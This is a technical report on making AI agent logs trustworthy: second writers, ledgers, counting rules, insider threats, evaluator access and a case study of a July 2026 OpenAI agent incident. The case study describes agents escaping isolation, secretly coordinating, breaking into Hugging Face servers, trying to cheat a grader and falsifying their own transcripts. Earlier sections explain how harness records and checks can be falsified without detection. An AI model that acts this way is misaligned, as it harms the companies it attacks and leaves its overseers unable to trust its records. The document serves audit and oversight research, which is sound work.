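Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting one. If the firm sent 500 emails in March, supporting its claim means matching all 500 to grants and showing that it sent no others. One email without a grant contradicts the claim, as long as the grant log is complete for the relevant period. The email of 6 March is therefore enough, even if the firm has lost every record of the other 499.

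An operator with something to hide could have a reason to keep fewer independent records, because auditors may be unable to tell that a claim is false without the records that contradict it. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to report a lost log as a failure in its own right. A contract or regulator could also penalise the loss.

### Four emails and three entries

In one version of Zhao and colleagues' email case, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

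The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness does not log. The harness may have dropped the entry, or somebody may have removed it and rebuilt the chain, since no outsider held an earlier head. A person using the same account may also have sent the email instead of the agent.

The verdict for the fourth email is "undecidable" because the gateway recorded the account but not the program or person using it. The policy covers only emails that the agent sent. If the agent sent this one, the verdict would be "contradicted", because the authorization server has no grant for it. The firm could avoid the problem by having the gateway record which program sent each message. An outside log head would have helped less, because it could show only whether someone had removed an entry after the head was taken.

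Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on a real agent.

### What sixteen agent frameworks keep

Most agents have no independent record to compare with their logs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no append-only log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. Three frameworks kept an audit log that was useful only to someone who trusted the framework, and the other thirteen had no audit log.

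A language model did the scoring in three separate passes, and a model from another vendor repeated the scoring and also got zero. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The sample leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and some of those may do better.

### False records with valid hashes

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a hash chain detects a false record written by the harness itself. They modified Aider, a coding agent, for 28 runs. In 14 runs, it left the model's first reply out of its record. In the other 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests passed. A hash chain over the record verified on all 28 runs because the records were already false when they were hashed, so there was no later change for the chain to detect.

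A harness can also leave things out by accident. In 28 runs of an unmodified version of SWE-agent, another coding agent, the model made 412 tool calls. The saved records lacked 37 of them (9%), across 19 runs. In 21 cases the model had called several tools at once, which SWE-agent does not allow. In 14 cases the call included an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two cases remain unexplained.

The rejected calls probably did no harm, but an investigator may still need to know about them. If an agent tried to run a forbidden command and the harness blocked it, the attempt could be the most important event in the run. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model but recorded neither the calls nor the rejections.

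The researchers looked for similar problems in 395 unaltered records from five harnesses. They judged 33 misleading, either because model output was missing or because the harness had stored its own text as the model's. SWE-agent had written 31 of the 33.

### How often readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can spot a false record from inconsistencies in it. They took 115 records of coding runs and made an altered copy of each by removing, changing or adding a message. Three language models and a panel of people then judged whether each record had been altered.

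| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected 85% of the alterations, but it also raised many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 records were altered, it would flag about 85 of those and about 375 of the 900 clean ones, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct. Among readers with a tolerable rate of false alarms, the best noticed about half of the alterations.

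Using the harness's record, the models identified what had gone wrong in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 3% to 17% from the finished code alone. But they overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. They described 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as corroborated, while a mechanical rule based on who wrote each passage put the share at 41% to 69%. An auditor who relies on a model's summary of a log should therefore check who wrote the passages it cites.

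Newer models may detect more omissions, but no reader can detect one that leaves the record exactly as it would have been if the event had never happened.

### A second writer at two boundaries

A *second writer* is a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues put theirs at two points that a harness cannot avoid. At the model boundary, a logging proxy records every request to the model and every reply. At the environment boundary, the sandbox records every process that starts, its exit code, and every file that changes. (An exit code is a number a program returns when it finishes, normally zero for success.)

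Both sets of records go into a hash-chained ledger, and a public timestamp service regularly stamps the ledger's latest entry. A small program also copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, which exposes any later edit.

The comparison breaks the ledger and the harness's record into units, such as one model reply or one tool result. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R is the set in the harness's record, a checker computes two lists:

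missing = L \ R, the units in the ledger but not in the record

unsupported = R \ L, the units in the record but not in the ledger

Suppose the ledger contains a request to run the tests, the result "1 failed", and the reply "I will fix this", but the harness's record replaces that reply with "all tests pass". The original reply is missing from the record, and "all tests pass" has no support in the ledger. Checking in only one direction would find either the omission or the invention, but not both. In the 28 Aider runs, the lists of missing and unsupported entries together identified every falsehood.

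The environment boundary also matters when a harness gives the model false results. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to replace a failed test result with a passing one before it reached the model or the record. The false result passed through the model boundary and into the ledger, so comparing the text revealed nothing. But the sandbox had recorded the exit code of the test process, which exposed the substitution on all 11 runs in which there was a failure to replace and raised no alarm on 14 normal runs.

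In two of the falsified runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported this from the harness's record alone, but when it also had the ledger, the false test result there misled it into saying the fault was fixed. So giving a reader both records is not much use, and a program has to compare them.

### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison in increasingly realistic conditions. An auditor normally has one record and no original to compare it with, and has to judge the record by rules written beforehand.

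| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs falsified as they happened | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Main set of runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not applicable |
| Runs with a second model, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, after additions to the exemptions |
| Runs with a third vendor's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
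| Two more harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The figure of 1 in 115 is too favourable. Some text in a harness's record legitimately has no counterpart in the ledger, so the rules need a list of exemptions. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a harness records the output of the last tool it runs but never sends that output back to the model. The researchers had exempted such output for one record format, and extended the exemption to two others after reading the records.

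The test with a third vendor's model removed that advantage, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison wrongly flagged no clean records. It did report missing units in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had really dropped those tool calls. When the researchers compared 199 clean records from this test and the previous one with ledgers from different tasks, the rules flagged all 199, so they were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

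Zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 runs a day would get about 350 false alarms daily. Each new record format also needs its own rule, which took 15 to 26 lines in this study, and the rule will probably produce some false alarms before its exemptions are right.

The result for the two additional harnesses depends on a correction. The scoring program the researchers had prepared could not properly read one harness's database export and found only three of eight omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the program found all eight, and the total of 52 includes them.

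Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add falsehoods that the comparison would miss. The original rules missed 35 of its 100 attempts. After the first 50, the researchers changed one line, and the repaired rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round. However, they also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness that the original rules had passed. An operator should expect to keep revising such rules if the harness's developers have a reason to defeat them.

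### Who watches the second writer

The ledger is reliable only if the harness cannot write to it or bypass it. In the 84 runs with the third vendor's model, the harness could reach the outside world only through the logging proxy, and no other connection succeeded.

But the operator controls the sandbox and could rewrite the ledger. The model's provider has its own copy of each call, which the operator cannot change. For those 84 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls, and all of those copies matched.

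This outside copy is useful to a company that rents a model from someone else. It is much less useful when the operator developed the model, as in the evaluation example, because the provider is then also the suspect. The researchers also retrieved the copies within a day, but a dispute may begin months later, when the provider may have deleted them.

The provider's copies cover only traffic with the model. At the environment boundary, the ledger contains a process's exit code but not its printed output. The ledger can prove that a model wrote "all tests pass", but not that the tests passed. The comparison also cannot reveal a whole run that took place outside the sandbox, such as the developer's unrecorded evaluation at 07:00.

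The study covered five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks of up to seven minutes each, all run by one research team. Agents that work for days, or that mainly deal with people instead of code, might cause problems that did not appear in these tests. Overhead does not seem to be a serious obstacle. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call, and the ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, or 2.78 times in the researchers' less efficient implementation.

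### Receipts, gateways and sequence numbers

A second writer can also be outside the sandbox, such as an attested gateway or the service that an agent calls. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the service signs a receipt for each call with its own key, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without the service's key.

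A valid receipt proves that one call took place, but not that the owner has all the receipts. An action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, and a service could collude with the operator. Services also have to choose to take part, and Figuera acknowledges that none currently has a reason to.

Numbering records can help show whether any are missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which separate recorders watch model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegation. Each channel has its own counter, so a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbering. But an event that reaches no recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. The paper therefore proposes that, before the system starts work, the operator publish a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not. An investigator can then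 tell whether a missing record was lost or was one the operator never promised to keep.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes the stricter requirement that selected actions be unable to take effect unless the system logs them. Telling an agent to log its own actions does not meet it, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. Even a system that meets the requirement guarantees entries only for the actions that someone thought to select.

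### Counting attempts and outcomes

Some logging schemes try to detect missing records by counting. CAP-SRP, from the VeritasChain Standards Organization, is meant to show whether an AI system refused harmful requests. The system logs an attempt when it receives a request, before any safety check, and later logs one outcome. The totals should satisfy

attempts = outputs + refusals + errors

This rule detects some missing records but not others, although VeritasChain Standards Organization's *CAP-SRP v0.1.0 Released* (2026) advertised in January that it "detects missing or manipulated records within any time window". Suppose an image generator receives 1,000 requests, produces 940 images, refuses 50 requests and fails on 10. One of the images is harmful, and the provider wants to hide it.

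| What the provider does | Attempts logged | Outcomes logged | Do the totals match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a complete log | 1,000 | 940 + 50 + 10 = 1,000 | Yes |
| Deletes the output record | 1,000 | 939 + 50 + 10 = 999 | No |
| Deletes the output record and its attempt | 999 | 939 + 50 + 10 = 999 | Yes |
| Never logs the request at all | 999 | 939 + 50 + 10 = 999 | Yes |
| Logs the output as a refusal | 1,000 | 939 + 51 + 10 = 1,000 | Yes |

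The rule catches only the clumsiest of these four ways to hide the image. A log can also break the rule when nothing is wrong, because a request still in progress has an attempt but no outcome.

Kamimura, the scheme's author, has since described its limits more accurately in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (2026), a draft for the IETF that sets out the rule. SCITT is an architecture for registering signed statements in a transparency log. The October version of the draft acknowledges that the rule cannot detect an attempt the system never logged, and that deleting an attempt together with its outcome leaves the totals equal. If the provider had already registered both records in an outside transparency log, that log would reveal the deletion, but it would not reveal a request the provider never registered or an output it registered as a refusal.

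Kamimura cites the Grok incident of January 2026 as a reason for the scheme. According to the draft, Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider said that moderation was working. Such a provider could leave the harmful requests out of the log and still satisfy the counting rule. The draft reports no known implementations by other organisations.

Detecting unlogged requests takes a count or a sample from outside the provider. An auditor could, for instance, send test requests from ordinary accounts and later check that each one has an attempt in the log. The scheme stores a hash of every prompt, so the auditor could look for matching hashes. If the provider left out a random fraction f of requests, the chance that k test requests would include at least one of them is

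1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance is about 95%. But a provider that wanted to hide harmful images would not leave out requests at random, so the auditor's test requests would have to resemble the ones the provider had reason to hide.

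## What insiders can change

A provider can leave requests out of its own log without breaking into anything, because its staff decide what the software records. Other insiders have different powers over a record. Five roles matter in the example of the eight-entry evaluation log, and in a small company one person may hold several of them.

| Role | Faults the role can cause alone | What would reveal them | What would not |
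|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who decides what the harness logs | Omission, fabrication | A second writer outside the harness | Hash chains, witnesses, locked storage, air gaps |
| Administrator of the log | Edit, deletion, truncation, reordering, and false entries at the end | For changes to old entries, a log head that left before the change | A check that uses only the stored log |
| Holder of the signing key | Fabrication, equivocation | For equivocation, recipients who compare heads. For fabrication, a second writer | A signature check |
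| Owner of the storage | Deletion, truncation | A log head and entry count held elsewhere | The retention lock, if the owner can close the account |
| Manager who chooses what the auditor sees | Equivocation, and withholding, which has the same effect as omission | An outside list of every log that exists | Proofs about the one log the auditor receives |

The engineer's choices are the hardest to judge afterwards, because an engineer might leave out a field to hide something or to save space. A missing field can make a policy impossible to check, as with the emails logged without their recipients. It can also hide who was responsible. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party tool that returns sensitive data. The log includes B's call but not that A started the task, so a reader may hold the wrong component responsible.

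The key holder can write eight entries for a run that never happened and give them a valid signature, all without access to the real log. If the developer tested three versions of a model and kept a log for each, the manager can hand over the most favorable log without falsifying anything, and every proof will pass. An auditor would discover the other two only if the developer had to register each run with an outsider before starting it.

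### The Post Office Horizon case

In the British Post Office case, the courts trusted records that one side controlled. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and supported. When the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the Post Office asserted for many years that Horizon was "robust", often in answer to subpostmasters' complaints.

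English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters were badly placed to find such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the detailed records.

When 555 subpostmasters sued, Fraser (2019) found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 people, some of whom had been to prison. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

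If Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts, a shortfall was weaker evidence against the person who ran the branch, and a defendant needed to know that. This was true even if the staff meant no harm.

If each branch had printed a log head every evening and kept the paper, a subpostmaster could have shown that someone had changed a day's transactions after that evening's printout. The printout would not have exposed a bug that miscalculated balances, because the log would have contained the wrong figures from the start. For that, the subpostmaster would have needed a record kept by someone else, such as a bank's figures for the same transactions.

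### Separating duties

*Separation of duties* means that nobody holds two roles that would together let them falsify a record and hide it. For the evaluation log, the developer could divide the work as follows:

1. The evaluation team runs the harness, which can add entries but not change them.
2. An infrastructure team administers the log but cannot sign log heads.
3. The security team holds the signing key but cannot write to the log.
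4. Another organisation owns the storage account.

If no log head has left the company, an administrator who wants to change entry 4 now needs the key holder's help. But someone who assigns permissions may be able to take on both roles alone. A manager whom both teams obey may also be able to get the entry changed without a willing accomplice, if staff follow the instruction without question. An auditor should therefore count everyone who could control both roles, which may be more people than the organisation chart suggests.

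A compromised logging pipeline could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Brömme lists separation of duties among the controls against this, but it helps only if different people run the component that captures messages and the one that checks it.

### Two-person approval

A developer can require a second person to approve rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting a log or shortening its retention period.

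1. An engineer submits the exact command, for example "delete log 117".
2. The system computes a hash of the command.
3. A second person, signed in to their own account, reads the command and approves that hash.
4. The system runs only a command that matches the hash, and records both names.

Without the hash, the engineer could get approval to delete log 117 and then delete log 118. Two people can still collude, and one person can act alone by controlling both accounts or by having a colleague who approves every request without reading it. Careless approval is probably the more common failure.

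### Splitting a key among five people

An operator can also split a signing key so that several holders must act together. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of five holders can use the key and any two cannot. The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key s in a curve. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives holder number x the share

f(x) = s + a·x + b·x² (mod 17)

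where "mod 17" means the remainder after division by 17. (Real schemes use a far larger prime number.) If s = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, holders 1 to 5 receive the shares 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover the key. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

s = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7

If holders 1 and 2 try to recover the key s without holder 3, they get s = f(3) − 3 (mod 17). Since f(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, so could s, and they learn nothing about the key from their two shares.

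Any three of the five key holders can sign anything if they collude, and there are ten such groups. A developer that employs three of the holders can sign a false log without any outsider, while one that employs two needs at least one outsider. Outside holders make it harder to gather three holders in an emergency. If three of the five lose their shares, nobody can recover the key.

The person who sets up the scheme has the whole key, and so does any machine on which three holders combine their shares. Threshold signatures remove the second weakness, because each holder computes part of a signature and nobody has to assemble the key. Brömme suggests one such method, FROST, but warns that its suitability depends on how independent the holders are and how the organisation recovers lost keys.

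Getting three people to sign is too slow for a harness that needs a signed head every minute. The operator could put the shares on five servers, but one administrator with access to three of those servers could then sign alone. Split keys therefore suit occasional decisions, such as approving a release, better than routine logging. They also don't help honest holders recognise a false log. All five could sign the head that covers the false approval in entry 8, because the hash doesn't show whether the entry is true.

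### Copies in another organisation

A copy held elsewhere protects the entries themselves:

1. The harness encrypts each batch of entries and sends it to the other organisation with a log head.
2. The holder checks that the batch continues the previous one, and stores it where the developer's staff have no access.
3. The two sides agree in advance who will keep the decryption key and who may ask for it.
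4. In a dispute, the investigator collects the copy directly from the holder.

Destroying both copies then takes two people, one in each organisation. With a second outside holder, destroying all the copies takes three. But if the contract lets the developer order the deletion of its data, one authorised employee may be enough.

Outside organizations that hold records are also targets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

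### Recording changes to the logging settings

If an engineer sets the harness to ignore events from the agent's monitor at 08:55 and sets it back at 09:50, the evaluation log will show that task 3 failed, but not that the agent switched its monitor off. Every entry is genuine, so no check of the log itself will fail.

The developer can guard against this by treating the settings as part of the record:

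1. The harness writes a hash of its current settings in the first entry of each run.
2. Anyone who wants to change them submits the old and new versions to a separate settings log, with a reason.
3. A second person approves the change.
4. The settings log sends its new head to an outside witness before the change takes effect.

An auditor can then see that someone switched off monitor events five minutes before the run. This does not help if the system was never set up to record those events, because there is no change to see. An engineer who can replace the harness program could also make it report the hash of the approved settings while using different ones. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat tools for observing AI agents as security-critical infrastructure, because agents have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The same precautions would make it harder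 for staff to switch off recording unnoticed.

| Defence | Who has to collude | People needed | How one person might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties, with no head outside | Log administrator and key holder | 2 | By assigning both roles to themselves |
| Two-person approval | Requester and approver | 2 | By controlling two accounts |
| 3-of-5 key | Any three holders | 3 | By keeping the key from the setup, or controlling three servers |
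| Copy in another organisation | Someone with deletion rights in each | 2 | By using a contractual right to order deletion |
| Log of settings changes | Requester and approver, to pass off a harmful change as routine | 2 | By leaving the event out of the original design |

These figures are minimums, and a real fraud may need more people because other staff could notice it. Once an honest outside witness holds a head that covers entry 4, changing that entry risks detection however many of the developer's employees cooperate, because someone could compare the altered log with the witness's head. Employees can still agree to leave an event out of the log before any head covers it.

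### When the developer chooses the evidence

AI developers are in a similar position to the Post Office. They run the system, write most of its records and usually decide what outsiders may see. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but could not publish most of its best evidence.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

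thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its access. METR saw internal test scores, figures on computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary.

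METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that material is missing and roughly what kind, much as a gap in numbered entries reveals a deletion, but they cannot check the reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. To understand why METR settled on about two, readers have to rely partly on its judgment of evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen.

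A company can also choose which evidence to publish without visible redactions. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied heavily on non-public tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

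METR read the public and private versions of the August report, along with other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A hash or signature on the public report could not have revealed this understatement.

### Reasons for confidentiality

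Companies have serious reasons to hold records back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Agent transcripts may also contain customers' private data.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the METR redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up in AI development could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR (2025) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risks and found its redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

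The company that judges what is too sensitive also has an interest in how the evidence looks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, disputes arise because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. The case for secrecy seems strongest for training methods. It is weaker for a list of the kinds of data METR examined, although the list could still reveal to a competitor what Anthropic measures.

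In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader objection. AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could simply verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator's conclusion therefore depends heavily on judgment, and if the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot find mistakes in that judgment or develop better standards.

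Hashes could ease part of this conflict. Before redacting a passage, the company could publish a hash of it combined with a random value, as in crypto-erasure. If a court later obtained the passage, or the company released it once it was no longer sensitive, anyone with the random value could check that it was the text METR had submitted. This would prevent later substitution but would not help readers in the meantime.

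### The terms for outside evaluators

METR had much less freedom in its early pilots. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR worked on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR asks people not to call that work an audit.

In October 2026, Anthropic began a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to CNA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need the company's approval to publish.

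OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. The attestation requirement protects against misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that might contradict its logs.

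### Internal auditors, evaluators and regulators

| Holder of a copy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Can see confidential records quickly and knows the systems | Works for the company it would have to accuse |
| Outside evaluator | Has its own reputation and may be able to publish | The company chooses it and sets the terms of access |
| Regulator | Can compel disclosure where the law allows | Often arrives after the event, and may lack technical staff |

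An internal team is useful against a single dishonest employee, especially if it reports to the board instead of the managers responsible for the release. It offers little reassurance to someone who suspects the whole company.

Outside evaluators are more independent, but not completely. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also has to earn their trust by keeping secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

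Reading a log on the company's own hardware also doesn't give an evaluator a copy of it. The evaluator should at least take away a log head, which the company would have little reason to refuse because the head does not reveal the transcripts.

A regulator can demand records that an evaluator can only request. The EU's AI Office will be able to order some operators to preserve documents, and thezvi suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. But a regulator that investigates a year later has to rely on whatever records the company kept.

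The company's internal auditors could therefore keep the full records in storage that the release team cannot control. An outside evaluator would receive a log head every minute and a notice before each evaluation run. A regulator would have the power to obtain the entries and compare them with the log heads the evaluator received. Under this arrangement, a manager could still choose which results to publish, but could not hide a registered run from the regulator without leaving a gap.

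## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of records

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that tests whether an agent can break into a piece of software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 exchanged messages through Artifactory, a store from which they could install software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and they were looking for clues about how to cheat the grader. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

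Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI let them examine its records at its offices for six days. The agents had a motive to falsify those records because they wrongly believed the grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI supplied the evidence about its own failure, so the investigators also had to consider what the company might have left out.

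### Who wrote the records

| Record | Who wrote it | Who could have changed it | Who selected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 agent transcripts | OpenAI's evaluation software | OpenAI's staff, and agents that could make the software record false entries | OpenAI, by keyword search |
| Dump of more than 70,000 messages and files | The agents, using Artifactory | OpenAI's staff, and agents with administrator access | OpenAI, which copied it on 20 July |
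| Hugging Face's server logs | Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's staff, and possibly agents that took over a server | Hugging Face |
| Agents' logs on an outside server | Software on a server the agents had taken over | The agents | Hugging Face, which retrieved what it could |

The message dump was never meant to be an audit log. The agents wrote their messages as folder names in Artifactory, where anyone with administrator access could edit or delete them. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to do so but found no case in which they succeeded. Agents had administrator access before OpenAI copied the messages, so the investigators could not rule out changes.

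### Hugging Face's logs as a second writer

OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face's logs provide a second, independent record of the incident. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in its own security data and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew which model had powered the attack.

The two companies' evidence matched on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own incident. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Neither company could easily have produced this match by editing its own logs.

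Hugging Face's later timeline depends partly on the agents' own logs, which limits its independence. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on the outside server, then compared them with its own platform logs. The agents had full control of that server and could have deleted entries before Hugging Face retrieved them. They also took full control of at least one Hugging Face production server, so any logs stored only there were also vulnerable to tampering.

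Hugging Face's logs also cover only what reached its systems. They can help show that an agent read a file, but not what the agents told each other inside OpenAI or how many of them took part. The investigators depended on OpenAI's records for that.

### What the investigators could establish

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which came from searches for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the dump and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

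OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. It selected them with a simple search for the message board's address. The investigators repeated the test on the combined set with a new sample of 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Identified a likely or certain author, but not the action | 6 |
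| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in the larger set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. Some activity was missing because resets returned agents' machines to an earlier state and erased the recent part of their transcripts, and some because other transcripts ended too early.

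This was a good test of whether the two datasets were consistent with each other, but OpenAI had supplied both. Any message that an agent deleted before 20 July could not have appeared in the sample. Agents that communicated only through other channels could also be missing. OpenAI estimated that the dump contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. The investigators considered this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

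The larger dataset changed the findings as well as the numbers. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying records. They found false tool-call entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within its time and computing constraints. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between:

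t = t₁ + (k ÷ n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the position of the action. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with 100 steps in between, the thirtieth step is estimated at 10:06. The formula assumes that every step takes equally long, so one slow command can make the estimate wrong.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which broadly confirmed the method. These tests are weaker evidence of its accuracy in stretches of a transcript with few known times. In one case, an agent appeared to tamper with its transcript before the message board existed,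 and the investigators suspect an error in the ordering, the timing or the classification.

The investigators' estimates for the main events agree well with OpenAI's technical report. The investigators put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI puts it at 09:41. However, the investigators reported that the agent found two credentials, while OpenAI reported 14.

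### Relying on OpenAI and on AI

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on its word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical was missing from 26 June to 6 July, when agents had used an earlier message board. OpenAI told them that switching to a new Artifactory server on 6 July had erased that board's messages. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had taken the old server offline a day earlier and "preserved its storage". Both statements could be true if the new server started empty and the old data survived elsewhere. In that case, a later investigator could ask for the old data.

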